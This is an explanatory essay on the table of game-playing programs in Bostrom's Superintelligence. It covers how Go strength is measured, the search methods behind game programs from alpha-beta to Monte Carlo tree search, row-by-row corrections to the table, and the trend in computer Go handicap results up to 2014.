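# Game-playing AI in the 2014 book Superintelligence, and its forecast for computer Go

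## The forecast, and how strength at Go is measured

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how people might build machines that far surpass human intelligence, and what could go wrong. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, opens with a chapter on the history of artificial intelligence and its abilities at the time of writing. The chapter includes a table rating programs for twelve games, most of which machines already played at least as well as the best people. The last row is for Go, an East Asian board game, with the rating "very strong amateur level".

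According to that row, the Zen series of Go programs had reached the rank of 6 dan in fast games as of 2012. Programs had been improving at "about 1 dan/year in recent years", and if they kept that up "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade". The forecast is loosely dated, since a decade ends in 2022 if counted from the Zen figure and in 2024 if counted from publication. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, by four games to one.

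The forecast depends on the dan, a unit few people outside Go know, and on a search method that was only eight years old when the book appeared.

### The game and its ranks

Go is more than 2,500 years old and is most popular in China, Japan and Korea. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds an opposing group captures it and removes it from the board. The aim is to surround more territory than the opponent. When neither player sees anything left to gain, both pass and count the score. Black goes first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives compensation points, called komi. Komi was 7½ points in the match between AlphaGo and Lee, and the half point rules out a draw.

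Go players rank themselves in kyu and dan. A beginner starts at about 30 kyu and improves toward 1 kyu. The next rank is 1 dan, and higher dan numbers mean stronger players. The gap between two players is measured in handicap stones, which the weaker player, as Black, places on the board before the game to make it even. One amateur rank is worth about one stone. *Rating System*, a help page of KGS, an online Go server where people and programs played each other, gives the example of a 2 dan who meets a 3 kyu. They are four ranks apart, so four stones should make a good game.

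The leading programs of the period earned their ranks on the KGS server, whose amateur scale goes up to 9 dan. KGS gives each player the rank that makes the results of all the ranked games they finished in the last 180 days most probable. According to KGS's *Rating System Math*, the calculation assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference in rank, and it takes one rank off White for every handicap stone. The operators admit that this is crude, because the effect of a rank difference varies with the players' strength and the effect of a handicap is probably not linear beyond a few stones. A KGS rank is therefore an estimate from games against whoever chose to play. Fast games probably also raise a program's rank somewhat, since they give its human opponents little time to think.

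Professionals have a separate dan scale, which runs from 1 to 9. Professional bodies award the ranks, and a professional 1 dan is far stronger than an amateur 1 dan. The steps are also much smaller, with less than three handicap stones separating 1 dan from 9 dan. Since nobody can rise above 9 dan, the top rank includes both ordinary 9-dan professionals and the few players who win world titles. Bostrom's forecast concerns a world champion, who would be stronger than the weakest 9-dan professionals, but the ranks don't show by how much.

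### Putting people and programs on one scale

Before 2015, programs rarely played professionals without a handicap, because the games would have been too one-sided. Drawing a trend line therefore requires converting results like "won with four stones against a 9 dan" into a single number. Nick Wedd, who kept a long record of such games, did this in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, and stated his assumptions. He counted one amateur grade as one stone and one professional grade as a third of a stone. He placed professional 1 dan at 6⅓ dan on the amateur scale, which makes professional 9 dan equal to amateur 9 dan. He valued a handicap of n stones at n − ½, because White moves first after Black's handicap stones are placed, and having the move is worth about half a stone.

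Two games from June 2012 illustrate the arithmetic. At a conference in Taipei, according to the game list on computer-go.info, the professional Joanne Missingham, 6 dan, gave Zen four stones and won. The next day Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan, also gave Zen four stones, and lost. Their ranks convert to 8 and 9 amateur dan, and subtracting 3½ for the handicap leaves 4½ and 5½. Wedd allows a margin of one stone in each direction, so Zen's win over Chou makes it somewhat unlikely that the program was weaker than 4½ dan, and its loss to Missingham makes it somewhat unlikely that it was stronger than 5½. This range is a little below the 6 dan in Bostrom's table, but two games are too few to establish a difference of half a rank.

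The same rules put a 6-dan program three stones below a 9-dan professional. At one dan a year, a program would close that gap in three years, but Bostrom wrote "about a decade". Either the last few stones are much harder to gain than the earlier ones, or the world champion is well above 9 dan on this scale, or the forecast allowed a wide margin.

Wedd listed the weaknesses of the data on the same page. The human ranks come from various national systems and online servers that "differ considerably", and with one minor exception the graph treats them all alike. The hardware ranged from two-core laptops to the 1,202 processors behind AlphaGo in October 2015. A person who studies one program can also learn to exploit its faults. In 1995 the program HandTalk, given a 13-stone handicap, beat two of three inseis, trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a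 5-kyu amateur, gave it 20 stones and won, after playing many games to find its faults (and perhaps against a weaker commercial version). This became less of a problem from about 2008, when the leading programs began to choose their moves partly at random and no longer reliably repeated the same blunder.

### Elo ratings

The second common yardstick comes from chess. An Elo rating is a number attached to a player, and only the difference between two ratings means anything. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in a statistics magazine, sets out the rule that a lead of 400 points makes a player ten times as likely to win as to lose. For players with ratings A and B, the first player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

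E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Take a lead of 230 points. The exponent is −0.575, ten to that power is 0.27, and 1 divided by 1.27 gives 0.79. The stronger player should take 79 games in a hundred. The figure is a useful one to remember, because Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper in which DeepMind introduced AlphaGo, equate 230 points with roughly one amateur dan on KGS. (The formula in their methods section has the natural exponential where the one above has a power of ten. With their constant of 1/400 that would give 64 percent, so the 79 must come from the usual version.)

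That equivalence is only approximate. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran between programs, Zen, with a best KGS rank of 6 dan, was rated 1,888, and Pachi, an open-source program ranked 2 dan on KGS, was rated 1,298. The difference is 590 points over four ranks, or about 148 per rank. This figure is rough because the versions on the server may have differed from those in the tournament. The web page *Elo Win Probability Calculator* gives a higher figure for the American Go Association's system, about 270 points per stone, but describes it as clearly too high for weak players. Under these two estimates, a player one rank stronger would have a 70 or 83 percent chance of winning. Ranks convert fairly well to handicap stones but rather badly to Elo points, so a trend that is straight when plotted in dan may be curved in Elo.

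### Why the chess method failed

For about fifty years, most game programs combined a search, which looked ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, a formula that scored how good each position was. The rule for combining them is called minimax. The program goes through every move it could make, every reply to each, and so on to a fixed depth, then scores the positions it reaches there. It then works backward, taking the highest score when it is the program's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's, since a competent opponent would choose the move that is worst for the program.

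Alpha–beta search gives the same answer as a full search but examines fewer positions. Suppose the program has fully examined move A and found that it guarantees a score of 3. It then looks at move B and finds that the first reply holds it to a score of 1. B can now be worth at most 1, whatever the other replies lead to, so the program drops B without looking at them. If the program examines the best moves first, the number of positions falls to about the square root of the full count, so it can look twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

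This was enough for superhuman play in chess, checkers and Othello. It did not work in Go, first because Go has many more legal moves. Silver and colleagues estimate that a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, compared with 250 and 150 for Go. With ideal pruning, looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) requires examining around 53 million positions in chess and nearly a trillion in Go. A Go program that examined the same number of positions as the chess program would look about six moves ahead.

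The second reason is that nobody had a quick way to judge a Go position. A chess program can evaluate a position fairly well by counting pieces, and a blunder changes the count almost at once. In Go all stones are alike and strong players capture few of them. A stone matters for how it influences fights and boundaries that may take shape a hundred moves later, much further ahead than any program can search. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on the methods behind game-playing programs, reports that no effective rule of thumb estimates territory quickly enough for a program to use while it runs.

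It is hard to say which of the two held Go programs back more. Wedd observed that from about 2000 to 2006 faster processors did little for Go programs, while chess programs used them to read ever deeper. The number of moves could explain that by itself. Even with ideal pruning, searching one move deeper takes about 16 times as much computation in Go and 6 times as much in chess, and processors that doubled in power every two years became only 8 times faster over those six years. Go programs were still weak in 1998, when, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, very strong players could give them 25 to 30 stones and win.

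### Monte Carlo tree search

Zen reached 6 dan using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method dating from 2006 that eased both problems. MCTS does not try every move, and in its basic form it has no evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays the game out from there many times, with random or nearly random moves on both sides, and counts how often each side wins. The rules determine who won each finished game, so the program does not have to judge the final position. Both sides play equally badly, so the side with the better position still tends to win more games.

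The program keeps a tree of positions in memory. For each position, it stores how many simulated games have passed through it and how many of those ended in a win. One round of the search has four steps.

1. Selection. The program starts at the current position and walks down the stored tree, at each point following the move with the best score under a formula given below, until it reaches a position that still has untried moves.
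2. Expansion. It picks one of the untried moves and adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. Simulation. From the new position it plays quick moves for both sides until the game ends. Early programs played purely at random. Later ones did better with small libraries of local patterns, usually 3×3 points, that suggest sensible replies.
4. Back-propagation. It carries the result back up the path it came down, adding one to every visit count and, if the game was a win, one to the win counts.

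In a two-player game, one side's win is the other's loss, so the program flips the value at every other level of the tree (*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, 2022). After thousands of rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest win rate, because a high win rate may rest on a few lucky games, whereas a move collects many visits only if it keeps doing well.

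The first step does most of the clever work. It has to divide a limited number of simulations between moves that look good and moves that the program has hardly tried. Gamblers face the same problem with a row of slot machines whose payouts they don't know, and the usual formula, an "upper confidence bound" or UCB, comes from the mathematics of that problem. MCTS with this rule goes by the name UCT. The score of a move is

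w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, w is how many of them it won, N is the number that have gone through the position it starts from, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for neglect, which shrinks as the move gets more visits and creeps up while the program spends its visits elsewhere.

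Plaat works through a small example with C = 1. The program has two moves, a and b, and has tried each once, winning with a and losing with b, so N is 2. Move a scores 1/1 + √(ln 2 / 1) = 1.83 and b scores 0/1 + √(ln 2 / 1) = 0.83. The program tries a again and wins. Now a scores 2/2 + √(ln 3 / 2) = 1.74 (Plaat gives 1.63, an arithmetic error) and b scores 0/1 + √(ln 3 / 1) = 1.05. Although a has just won again, its lead has shrunk from 1.00 to 0.69. If a never loses, then after ten simulations, nine of them through a, the scores are 1.51 for a and 1.52 for b, so the program tries b in the eleventh. The formula ensures this second try, which is useful because one random loss is poor evidence against a move.

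How soon that happens depends on C. Plaat gives 1 and 0.1 as typical starting values for Go programs, and *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) treats √2 as the default. With C at 0.1, the program in the example would not return to b until it had run about 10^43 simulations, far more than any computer could run. Real moves don't win every playout, so the effect is milder in practice, but programmers still had to tune C by experiment. Plaat advises keeping it low when computing power is short and raising it when there is more.

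Given enough simulations, UCT's values are guaranteed to converge on those a complete minimax search would find. No Go program runs anywhere near enough, but UCT was attractive in practice because extra computing power helped again. Simulated games can run side by side on many processors, which Wedd names as one reason programs began improving again after 2006. Playouts were the weak point, because fast, nearly random games often misjudge a position, for instance when one side survives only by finding a single exact sequence of replies. Silver and colleagues describe evaluation by playouts as frequently inaccurate. AlphaGo kept the tree search and the playouts, and added neural networks to propose moves and judge positions.

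## The book's table of game-playing programs, row by row

The Go forecast is the last of twelve rows in Bostrom's table, and the other eleven are a fair test of how far to trust it. Most of the verdicts hold up, but the history behind them is less reliable. The endnotes give a source for nearly every row, and in three rows (checkers, chess and *Jeopardy!*) the source's publication date alone shows that something is wrong. A short version of the table follows.

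| Game | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Superhuman | Arthur Samuel's program learns to beat its author (1950s); Chinook beats the human champion (1994); Jonathan Schaeffer's team solves the game (2002) |
| Backgammon | Superhuman | BKG beats the world champion, with lucky dice (1979); TD-Gammon reaches championship level (1992) |
| Traveller TCS | Superhuman in collaboration with a human | Eurisko wins the US championship (1981 and 1982) |
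| Othello | Superhuman | Logistello wins all six games against the world champion (1997) |
| Chess | Superhuman | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov (1997) |
| Crosswords | Expert level | Proverb outdoes the average solver (1999); Dr. Fill finishes in the top quarter of a national tournament (2012) |
| Scrabble | Superhuman | Programs surpass the best players (by 2002) |
| Bridge | Equal to the best | Programs reach parity with the best players (by 2005) |
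| *Jeopardy!* | Superhuman | IBM's Watson beats the two greatest champions (2010) |
| Poker | Varied | Slightly below the best at full-ring Texas hold 'em; superhuman in some variants |
| FreeCell | Superhuman | A solver with evolved rules of thumb beats high-ranking players |
| Go | Very strong amateur level | Zen reaches 6 dan in fast games (2012) |

Traveller TCS is a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. FreeCell is a solitaire card game, and "full-ring" poker means a table of nine or ten players.

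### Checkers

Schaeffer and colleagues began the Chinook project at the University of Alberta in 1989. The program used alpha–beta search with a hand-tuned evaluation function, a large book of opening moves, and an endgame database. The database held the exact value (win, loss or draw) of positions with only a few pieces left, so the search could stop at one of them with a known result instead of an estimate. By 1994 it covered 148 billion positions, and in most games Chinook could determine the result within the first ten moves.

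The champion Chinook supposedly beat that year was Marion Tinsley, who had lost five games between 1950 and their first title match in 1992. Chinook had earned the right to challenge him by finishing second to him in the 1990 US championship. The American and English federations refused to let a computer play for a human title, so Tinsley resigned the title and signed up to play Chinook anyway. The federations then hastily created a separate man–machine championship. Tinsley won the 1992 match four wins to two, with 33 draws.

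The rematch took place in Boston in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley, who was ill, withdrew, and Chinook took the title without winning a game. His words, "I resign the match and the title to Chinook," still haunted Schaeffer 25 years later (Schaeffer 2019). Doctors diagnosed Tinsley with cancer a week after he withdrew. Don Lafferty, probably the second-best human player, then challenged Chinook to twenty games. Each side won one and the other 18 were drawn, according to the match records in the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*.

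Chinook did beat a reigning human champion, Derek Oldbury, in April 1994. Oldbury had received the official title when Tinsley resigned, and he lost a test match to Chinook by three games to none, with nine draws. Both sides agreed to keep the score secret until after the Boston match. Checkers players regarded Tinsley as the better player, so this result would have been weaker evidence for the verdict, but unlike the Boston match, it fits the wording of the row.

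The table dates the solving of checkers to 2002, five years too early. *Checkers Is Solved*, the paper cited in the endnote, came out in *Science* in 2007, and a news report of the same day, *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), says the computation ended in late April of that year. IEEE Spectrum describes how the proof worked. Schaeffer's team built the endgame database backward from finished games, and by 1996, after seven years, it included every position with up to eight pieces. Schaeffer then suspended the work for lack of computing power. The finished database goes up to ten pieces and holds 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. A separate search ran forward from the start of the game until it met the database. Bostrom mentions the 39 trillion positions, so the row describes the 2007 result.

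The row also exaggerates the result. Bostrom uses "solving" checkers to mean producing a program that always makes the best possible move. The team claimed only a weak solution, which is a proof that the game is a draw from the starting position and a strategy that never loses from there. Such a proof needs one good reply to each of the opponent's moves and can ignore every position that the strategy avoids. This saves a great deal of work, since checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions and the database covers roughly one in thirteen million of them. The proof therefore does not settle every tournament game, because serious players begin from one of 144 openings drawn at random.

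The "superhuman" rating is still right, but it means less in a game where correct play leads to a draw, because a very strong person can draw against a perfect opponent most of the time.

### Chess

Kasparov, then world champion, won the first of his two matches against IBM's Deep Blue, in Philadelphia in February 1996, and lost the second, in New York in May 1997, by 3½ to 2½. Chabris notes in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov remained champion because the title was not at stake. Deep Blue used alpha–beta search on special chess hardware, and Kasparov put the 1996 machine's speed at more than 100 million positions a second.

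Bostrom adds that Kasparov claimed to have seen glimpses of true intelligence and creativity in some of the computer's moves. The endnote cites a magazine article from March 1996, more than a year before the 1997 New York match that the row suggests Kasparov was talking about. The article, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, describes the first game in Philadelphia, where Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily capture it, in return for breaking up Kasparov's pawns and opening the board. Kasparov called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He thought a computer would never make it, because computers judged positions mainly by counting material and could not weigh the long-term effects of a damaged pawn structure. Deep Blue won the game. A year later, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov confirmed that the earlier article was about this game.

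The same article also explains the move. Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line up to the point, six moves on, where it won the pawn back. As far as the program was concerned there had been no sacrifice. Kasparov was reassured, and spent the last five games steering toward positions that gave the computer nothing concrete to calculate. The article ends by allowing that there had been some signs of intelligence, of a weird, inefficient and inflexible kind. The row would have been more useful with this part of the story in it, because it illustrates the point that the book goes on to make about chess programs. (Press accounts from 1997 do have Kasparov speaking of creativity in the machine's play, but as a reason to suspect that people had helped it.)

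It is doubtful that Deep Blue was the stronger player in 1997. Its score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, and the match would have been tied if one of its wins had been a draw. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) makes the same objection and uses ratings instead. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, above Kasparov's peak of 2,851, which was then the human record. By this measure computers overtook people nine years after the match. The comparison is rough, because programs on such lists play mostly against each other, but the 1997 result alone is too weak to support the verdict.

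By 2014 the "superhuman" rating for chess no longer depended on Deep Blue's win in 1997. By about 2009 a chess program on a phone could beat the best human players, and by about 2017 engines were beating people who had engines to help them. The best program on the Swedish list was rated 3,558 in July 2020, while the highest human rating on record is 2,882. The program rating had risen 656 points in fourteen years, or 47 a year, close to the historical rate of about 50 given in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). That essay predicted that the growth would soon stop, citing the computer scientist Ken Regan's estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600. If he is right, a program rated 3,500 would already score 36 percent against a perfect opponent. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit.

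### Backgammon and Othello

In these two games the programs learned to judge positions, except for BKG, the backgammon program that beat the world champion in 1979. Its author, Hans Berliner, attributed the win to luck with the dice. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM, used a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, to estimate who would win from a given position. The weights started out random, and the program improved them by playing against itself.

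The method is temporal-difference learning. After each move, the program compares its estimate for the position it has just left with its estimate for the new one, and corrects the older estimate toward the newer:

V(old) ← V(old) + α × (V(new) − V(old))

Here V is the estimated chance of winning and α is a small number that sets the size of the correction. If the program estimated its chances at 0.50 before a move and 0.60 after it, then with α at 0.1 it raises the old estimate to 0.51. At the end of the game the true result, 1 or 0, replaces V(new). Only this last step provides reliable information, which gradually spreads back to earlier positions over hundreds of thousands of games. A network can't store a separate number for each position, so the program adjusts the weights slightly to move the estimate in the right direction, which also changes the estimates for similar positions.

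MIT's *Status of AI Game Players* (2004) describes a version of TD-Gammon that had 160 units in the middle layer of its network and looked three moves ahead. Looking further takes much more computation in backgammon, because the program has to consider all 21 different rolls of two dice at every turn. According to the same page, TD-Gammon played near the level of the strongest grandmasters, which agrees with the table. It never beat the champion in a conclusive match, since luck plays so large a part in backgammon that such a match would have to be very long. Its successors, such as GNU Backgammon, are now so much stronger than people that tournament players use them to count their own mistakes.

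Othello gave a much clearer result. Logistello, which Michael Buro wrote alone over five years, won all six games against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in August 1997. Like Chinook, it used alpha–beta search, but Buro had the computer work out the evaluation function by fitting a weight to each pattern of discs along edges, diagonals and corners, using a large collection of positions whose outcome was known. According to MIT's page, Othello champions now refuse to play computers. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a computation showing that perfect play from the opening position ends in a draw, which would make Othello a solved game like checkers.

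In the same years, the Chinook team tried to set their program's weights automatically, using linear equations, neural networks and genetic algorithms. None of these worked as well as tuning the weights by hand, which the team hated and hoped never to do again.

### Traveller TCS and FreeCell

The table includes Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that played the game Traveller TCS. Players received an imaginary budget and a thick book of rules, designed a fleet, and fought other fleets. Eurisko contained rules of thumb for designing fleets and rules for modifying those rules of thumb. It tested designs against each other in simulated battles and kept what worked, while Lenat reviewed the results and discarded what was useless. Lenat and Eurisko won the US championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules to block the program's odd strategies.

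An endnote quotes Lenat, who gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone. The opponents were hobbyists in a game without professionals or ratings, so "superhuman in collaboration with a human" rests on two tournament wins, and the only sources cited for the row are two papers by Lenat himself. No other program seems to have taken up the game since 1982.

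The FreeCell program evolved its rules more literally, with a genetic algorithm. All the cards in FreeCell lie face up, so a computer can solve a deal by searching through sequences of moves if it has some way to tell which positions are close to a solution. The genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate rules for scoring positions and tests each on a set of deals. It keeps the rules that solve the most deals with the least searching, then combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. Bostrom points out that the generalized game is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that no known method solves every large version of it quickly. The ordinary 52-card game is much easier. Freely available solvers now handle almost any deal, and all but one of the 32,000 numbered deals in Microsoft's original version have a solution.

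### Crosswords, Scrabble and *Jeopardy!*

Matt Ginsberg's crossword program, Dr. Fill, retrieved candidate answers for each clue from dictionaries and a large store of old puzzles, and gave each a score. It then searched for the highest-scoring set of answers whose crossing letters agreed. Because the crossings could correct a bad guess, the program did not need to understand clues very well, but the clues had to be of a familiar kind. In the 2012 tournament it completed the puzzle that people rated hardest, but failed on some that required writing answers backward or diagonally. It placed in the top quarter, so the table's rating of "expert level" was generous. In 2021 Dr. Fill, with a new neural network for answering clues, finished ahead of every human entrant in the same tournament.

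Scrabble is easier for a machine, which can hold the whole word list in memory and find every legal play almost instantly. Brian Sheppard's Maven scored each play by the points it earned plus the value of the letters it left on the rack, then compared the best few by simulating the next turns many times with random draws. According to MIT's page, Maven beat the champions Joel Sherman and Matt Graham. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* dates this to 1998 and says they played as a team. The table's "as of 2002" is the year of Sheppard's article. People have not regained the lead, though a strong player with good tiles can still win a game.

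Watson's match took place in 2011, not 2010. The endnote cites a *New York Times* report of February 16, 2011, the day the last episode aired. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. For each clue, it searched a large store of text and produced hundreds of possible answers. Many scoring programs then checked each answer against the passages it came from. Watson combined the scores into a confidence estimate and buzzed only if it was high enough. It received the clues as text rather than speech. The margin exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because all three contestants knew many of the answers and Watson was extremely quick on the buzzer. General-purpose language models now answer questions like these without being built for quiz shows.

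### Bridge and poker

Alpha–beta search requires a position that both players can see, so it doesn't apply directly to games with hidden cards. GIB, another of Ginsberg's programs, got around this in bridge by dealing the unseen cards at random many times, in ways that fitted the bidding and the play so far. It worked out the best play for each deal as if all the cards lay face up, then chose the card that did best on average. This method is effective, but because it treats every card as visible to everyone, it gives no value to finding out where a card is or to concealing one's own.

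The table's verdict on bridge, "equal to the best", has the weakest support of any in the table. The endnote cites Wikipedia. MIT's 2004 page ranks GIB among the world's top players, but assessments of this kind tended to cover only the play of the cards, not the auction that comes before it. The nearest thing to a test in 2005 was a series of matches between Jack, then the leading program, and seven top Dutch pairs. Jack beat three pairs and lost overall by 359 points to 385. That is close enough to explain why Bostrom wrote "parity", although the opponents were the best in only one country. Later progress hasn't clearly settled the matter. In 2022 NooK, a program by the French company NukkAI, did better than eight world champions in Paris, but only at playing the cards in a fixed contract, with no bidding.

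Poker has changed the most of any game in the table. A poker program can't look for a single best move, because a player who always does the same thing with the same cards is predictable. It needs a mixture of actions that no opponent can exploit. The usual way to find one is counterfactual regret minimization, in which the program plays against itself and, after each decision, works out how much better the other choices would have done. It adds up these differences, called regrets, and chooses each action in proportion to its total. If calling has a regret of 30, raising 10 and folding none, it calls three quarters of the time and raises one quarter of the time. In a two-player game, the average of these mixtures over a very large number of hands approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run.

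The table's rating of "varied" for poker was fair in 2014 but soon went out of date. In 2015 the University of Alberta's Cepheus came so close to perfect play in two-player limit hold 'em that a lifetime of games would not be enough to show that it fell short. Programs beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold 'em in 2017 and at the six-player game in 2019. The doubt in the table was about full-ring games, and the best-known matches have had at most six players, but hardly anyone would now expect humans to win.

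### What the table is for

Bostrom expected readers to wonder why a book about superintelligence spends so long on games, and he explains in an endnote that they offer "some of the clearest measures of human vs. AI performance". A game has fixed rules and a result, and strong human players have ratings or titles to compare a program with. The rows above show that even these measures depend on details such as a champion's health, the length of a match, or whether bridge includes the bidding. They are still much clearer than any available for skills like writing or management.

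Bostrom then says that game-playing programs no longer seem impressive because our standards keep adjusting to what machines can do. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor", which few people would say now. John McCarthy, who organized the 1956 workshop where AI began as a field, complained that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works.

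But Bostrom also concedes in the chapter that chess was a smaller triumph than people had expected. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength "would bring us within an ace of" a machine far more intelligent than any person. Three years later, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program able to do that would be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. The reasoning behind these predictions was sensible. Great players seem to form abstract concepts, plan flexibly and model their opponents, so a machine that matched them would presumably have to do the same. But a fast search with a decent evaluation function turned out to be enough, and a program built that way can only play chess.

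These two explanations conflict. If chess never required general intelligence, then people who lost interest after 1997 were correcting a mistake that Good and Hofstadter had also made, not moving the goalposts. They had learned that chess was a poor test. McCarthy's complaint is fair only where the machine has the ability that people originally cared about. Kasparov raised the underlying question in 1996, asking whether a move is intelligent if the computer makes it for reasons quite unlike a person's, and left it to the philosophers. Epstein goes further in *Playing for More than the Win*, arguing that the pursuit of skilled play can leave out significant parts of intelligence, including abilities that society needs.

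Bostrom draws a further lesson from chess. Playing chess well seemed to demand general intelligence, but a simple algorithm turned out to be enough. The same might be true of general reasoning, or of some key ability in programming. A simple method could exist even if the best one known is complicated. Bostrom offers this as speculation, and the argument is only suggestive, since chess may have been easy because it is so unlike general reasoning. Still, the argument makes the narrowness of game programs weaker evidence that general intelligence is far away.

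An endnote also qualifies the claim that such programs are narrow. Researchers had recently made progress in learning to evaluate positions from simulated games, and Bostrom thought that many of the underlying algorithms would therefore probably work well for many other games. In 2014 the record was mixed, with success in backgammon and Othello and failure in checkers. His guess proved right in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, by playing against itself, with the same learning method for both and no human games. AI Impacts puts its chess rating just below 3,500. The method was general across board games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each program was still as narrow as Deep Blue.

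## The Go trend up to 2014 and the forecasts drawn from it

Go is the only game in Bostrom's table with a forecast. The endnote to the row cites only data from the KGS server, and Bostrom shows no calculation behind "about a decade". Two records from the time can be used to check the figure. Handicap games between programs and strong human players date from the 1980s, and programs' ranks on KGS date from the mid-2000s. The two records roughly agree on how strong programs were in 2012, but extrapolating either one to a date as late as 2022 requires some extra assumptions.

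### Handicap games up to 2006

For most of the 1990s, the main public test of a Go program was the Ing Challenge. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan held a yearly tournament for programs, and the winner then played three young players, usually inseis, who gave it a large handicap. A program that won two of the three games took a prize, and the foundation then offered only the next prize, for a smaller handicap. The last prize, for beating the inseis on even terms, was 40 million Taiwanese dollars (more than a million US dollars).

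According to the match list on computer-go.info, the program Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991. HandTalk won the 15-stone and 13-stone prizes on the same day in 1995, and the 11-stone prize two years later. No program won the nine-stone prize. Three programs tried, in 1998, 1999 and 2000, and each lost all three games. If the opponents were about amateur 6 dan, as Wedd assumes, Wedd's rules put Goliath between 11 and 12 kyu in 1991 and HandTalk between 5 and 6 kyu in 1997, a gain of six stones in six years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a study of how fast various kinds of software improve, interprets the same games as progress of a bit under a stone a year, with jumps. The prizes caused some of the jumps, because a program could only show improvement in steps of two stones.

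The opponents were not equally strong. In 1991 they were 5 dans, in 1993 they were 12-year-olds ranked 3 dan, and in 1995 HandTalk won its two prizes against a nine-year-old and two ten-year-old youth champions. A game from July 1997 raises a worse problem. According to the University of Alberta's *Computer Go Game Records*, Janice Kim, a professional 1 dan, gave HandTalk 25 stones at an AI conference and still won, but only by a few points. By Wedd's rules, that puts HandTalk at about 19 kyu. Four months later it beat two inseis with an 11-stone handicap. The two results are almost 14 stones apart, more than twice the progress that the Ing games seem to show over six years. Wedd's graph leaves out handicaps of 18 stones or more, so it includes the Ing games but not Kim's.

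There is very little evidence after 2000. The match list has three full-board games between 2001 and 2005. In two of them, David Fotland's program Many Faces of Go received a 15-stone handicap and beat a strong young player. In the third, Go++ received nine stones and beat a 5-kyu amateur. HandTalk had done better in 1997, so these games show no improvement, but nobody seems to have tried a smaller handicap.

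A more useful comparison for HandTalk's 11-stone wins is the next landmark, in August 2008, when the French program MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. By Wedd's rules, MoGo was then about 1 kyu. That is less than five stones of progress in almost eleven years, or under half a stone a year, even though programmers had been using MCTS for the last two of those years. This fits Wedd's view that Go programs could make little use of faster processors before 2006. A page on computer-go.info about a bet made in 1997 puts the best programs of that year at around 1 kyu, which would mean no progress in eleven years. That figure was probably too generous, because programs then rarely played in human tournaments and had no proper ranks.

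Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The figures for the early years rely on estimates by Fotland and by Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, and Fotland warned that the early data were poor. Grace's average is not far off, since the converted strengths rose by 16 stones, or 0.8 a year, from Goliath's win in 1991 to the best results of 2012. But progress was slow for a decade and then very fast for a few years, and a forecaster in 2014 had to decide which rate to project forward.

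### From nine stones to four

The table below lists some of the main wins by programs over professionals after 2006, again from computer-go.info. The last column uses Wedd's rules to convert each result to a scale where 1 dan is 1 and 1 kyu is 0.

| Date | Program | Opponent (professional rank) | Handicap | Implied strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim (8 dan) | 9 stones | 0.2 |
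| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba (4 dan) | 7 stones | 0.8 |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba (4 dan) | 6 stones | 1.8 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi (6 dan) | 5 stones | 3.5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya (9 dan) | 4 stones | 5.5 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida (9 dan) | 4 stones | 5.5 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda (9 dan) | 4 stones | 5.5 |

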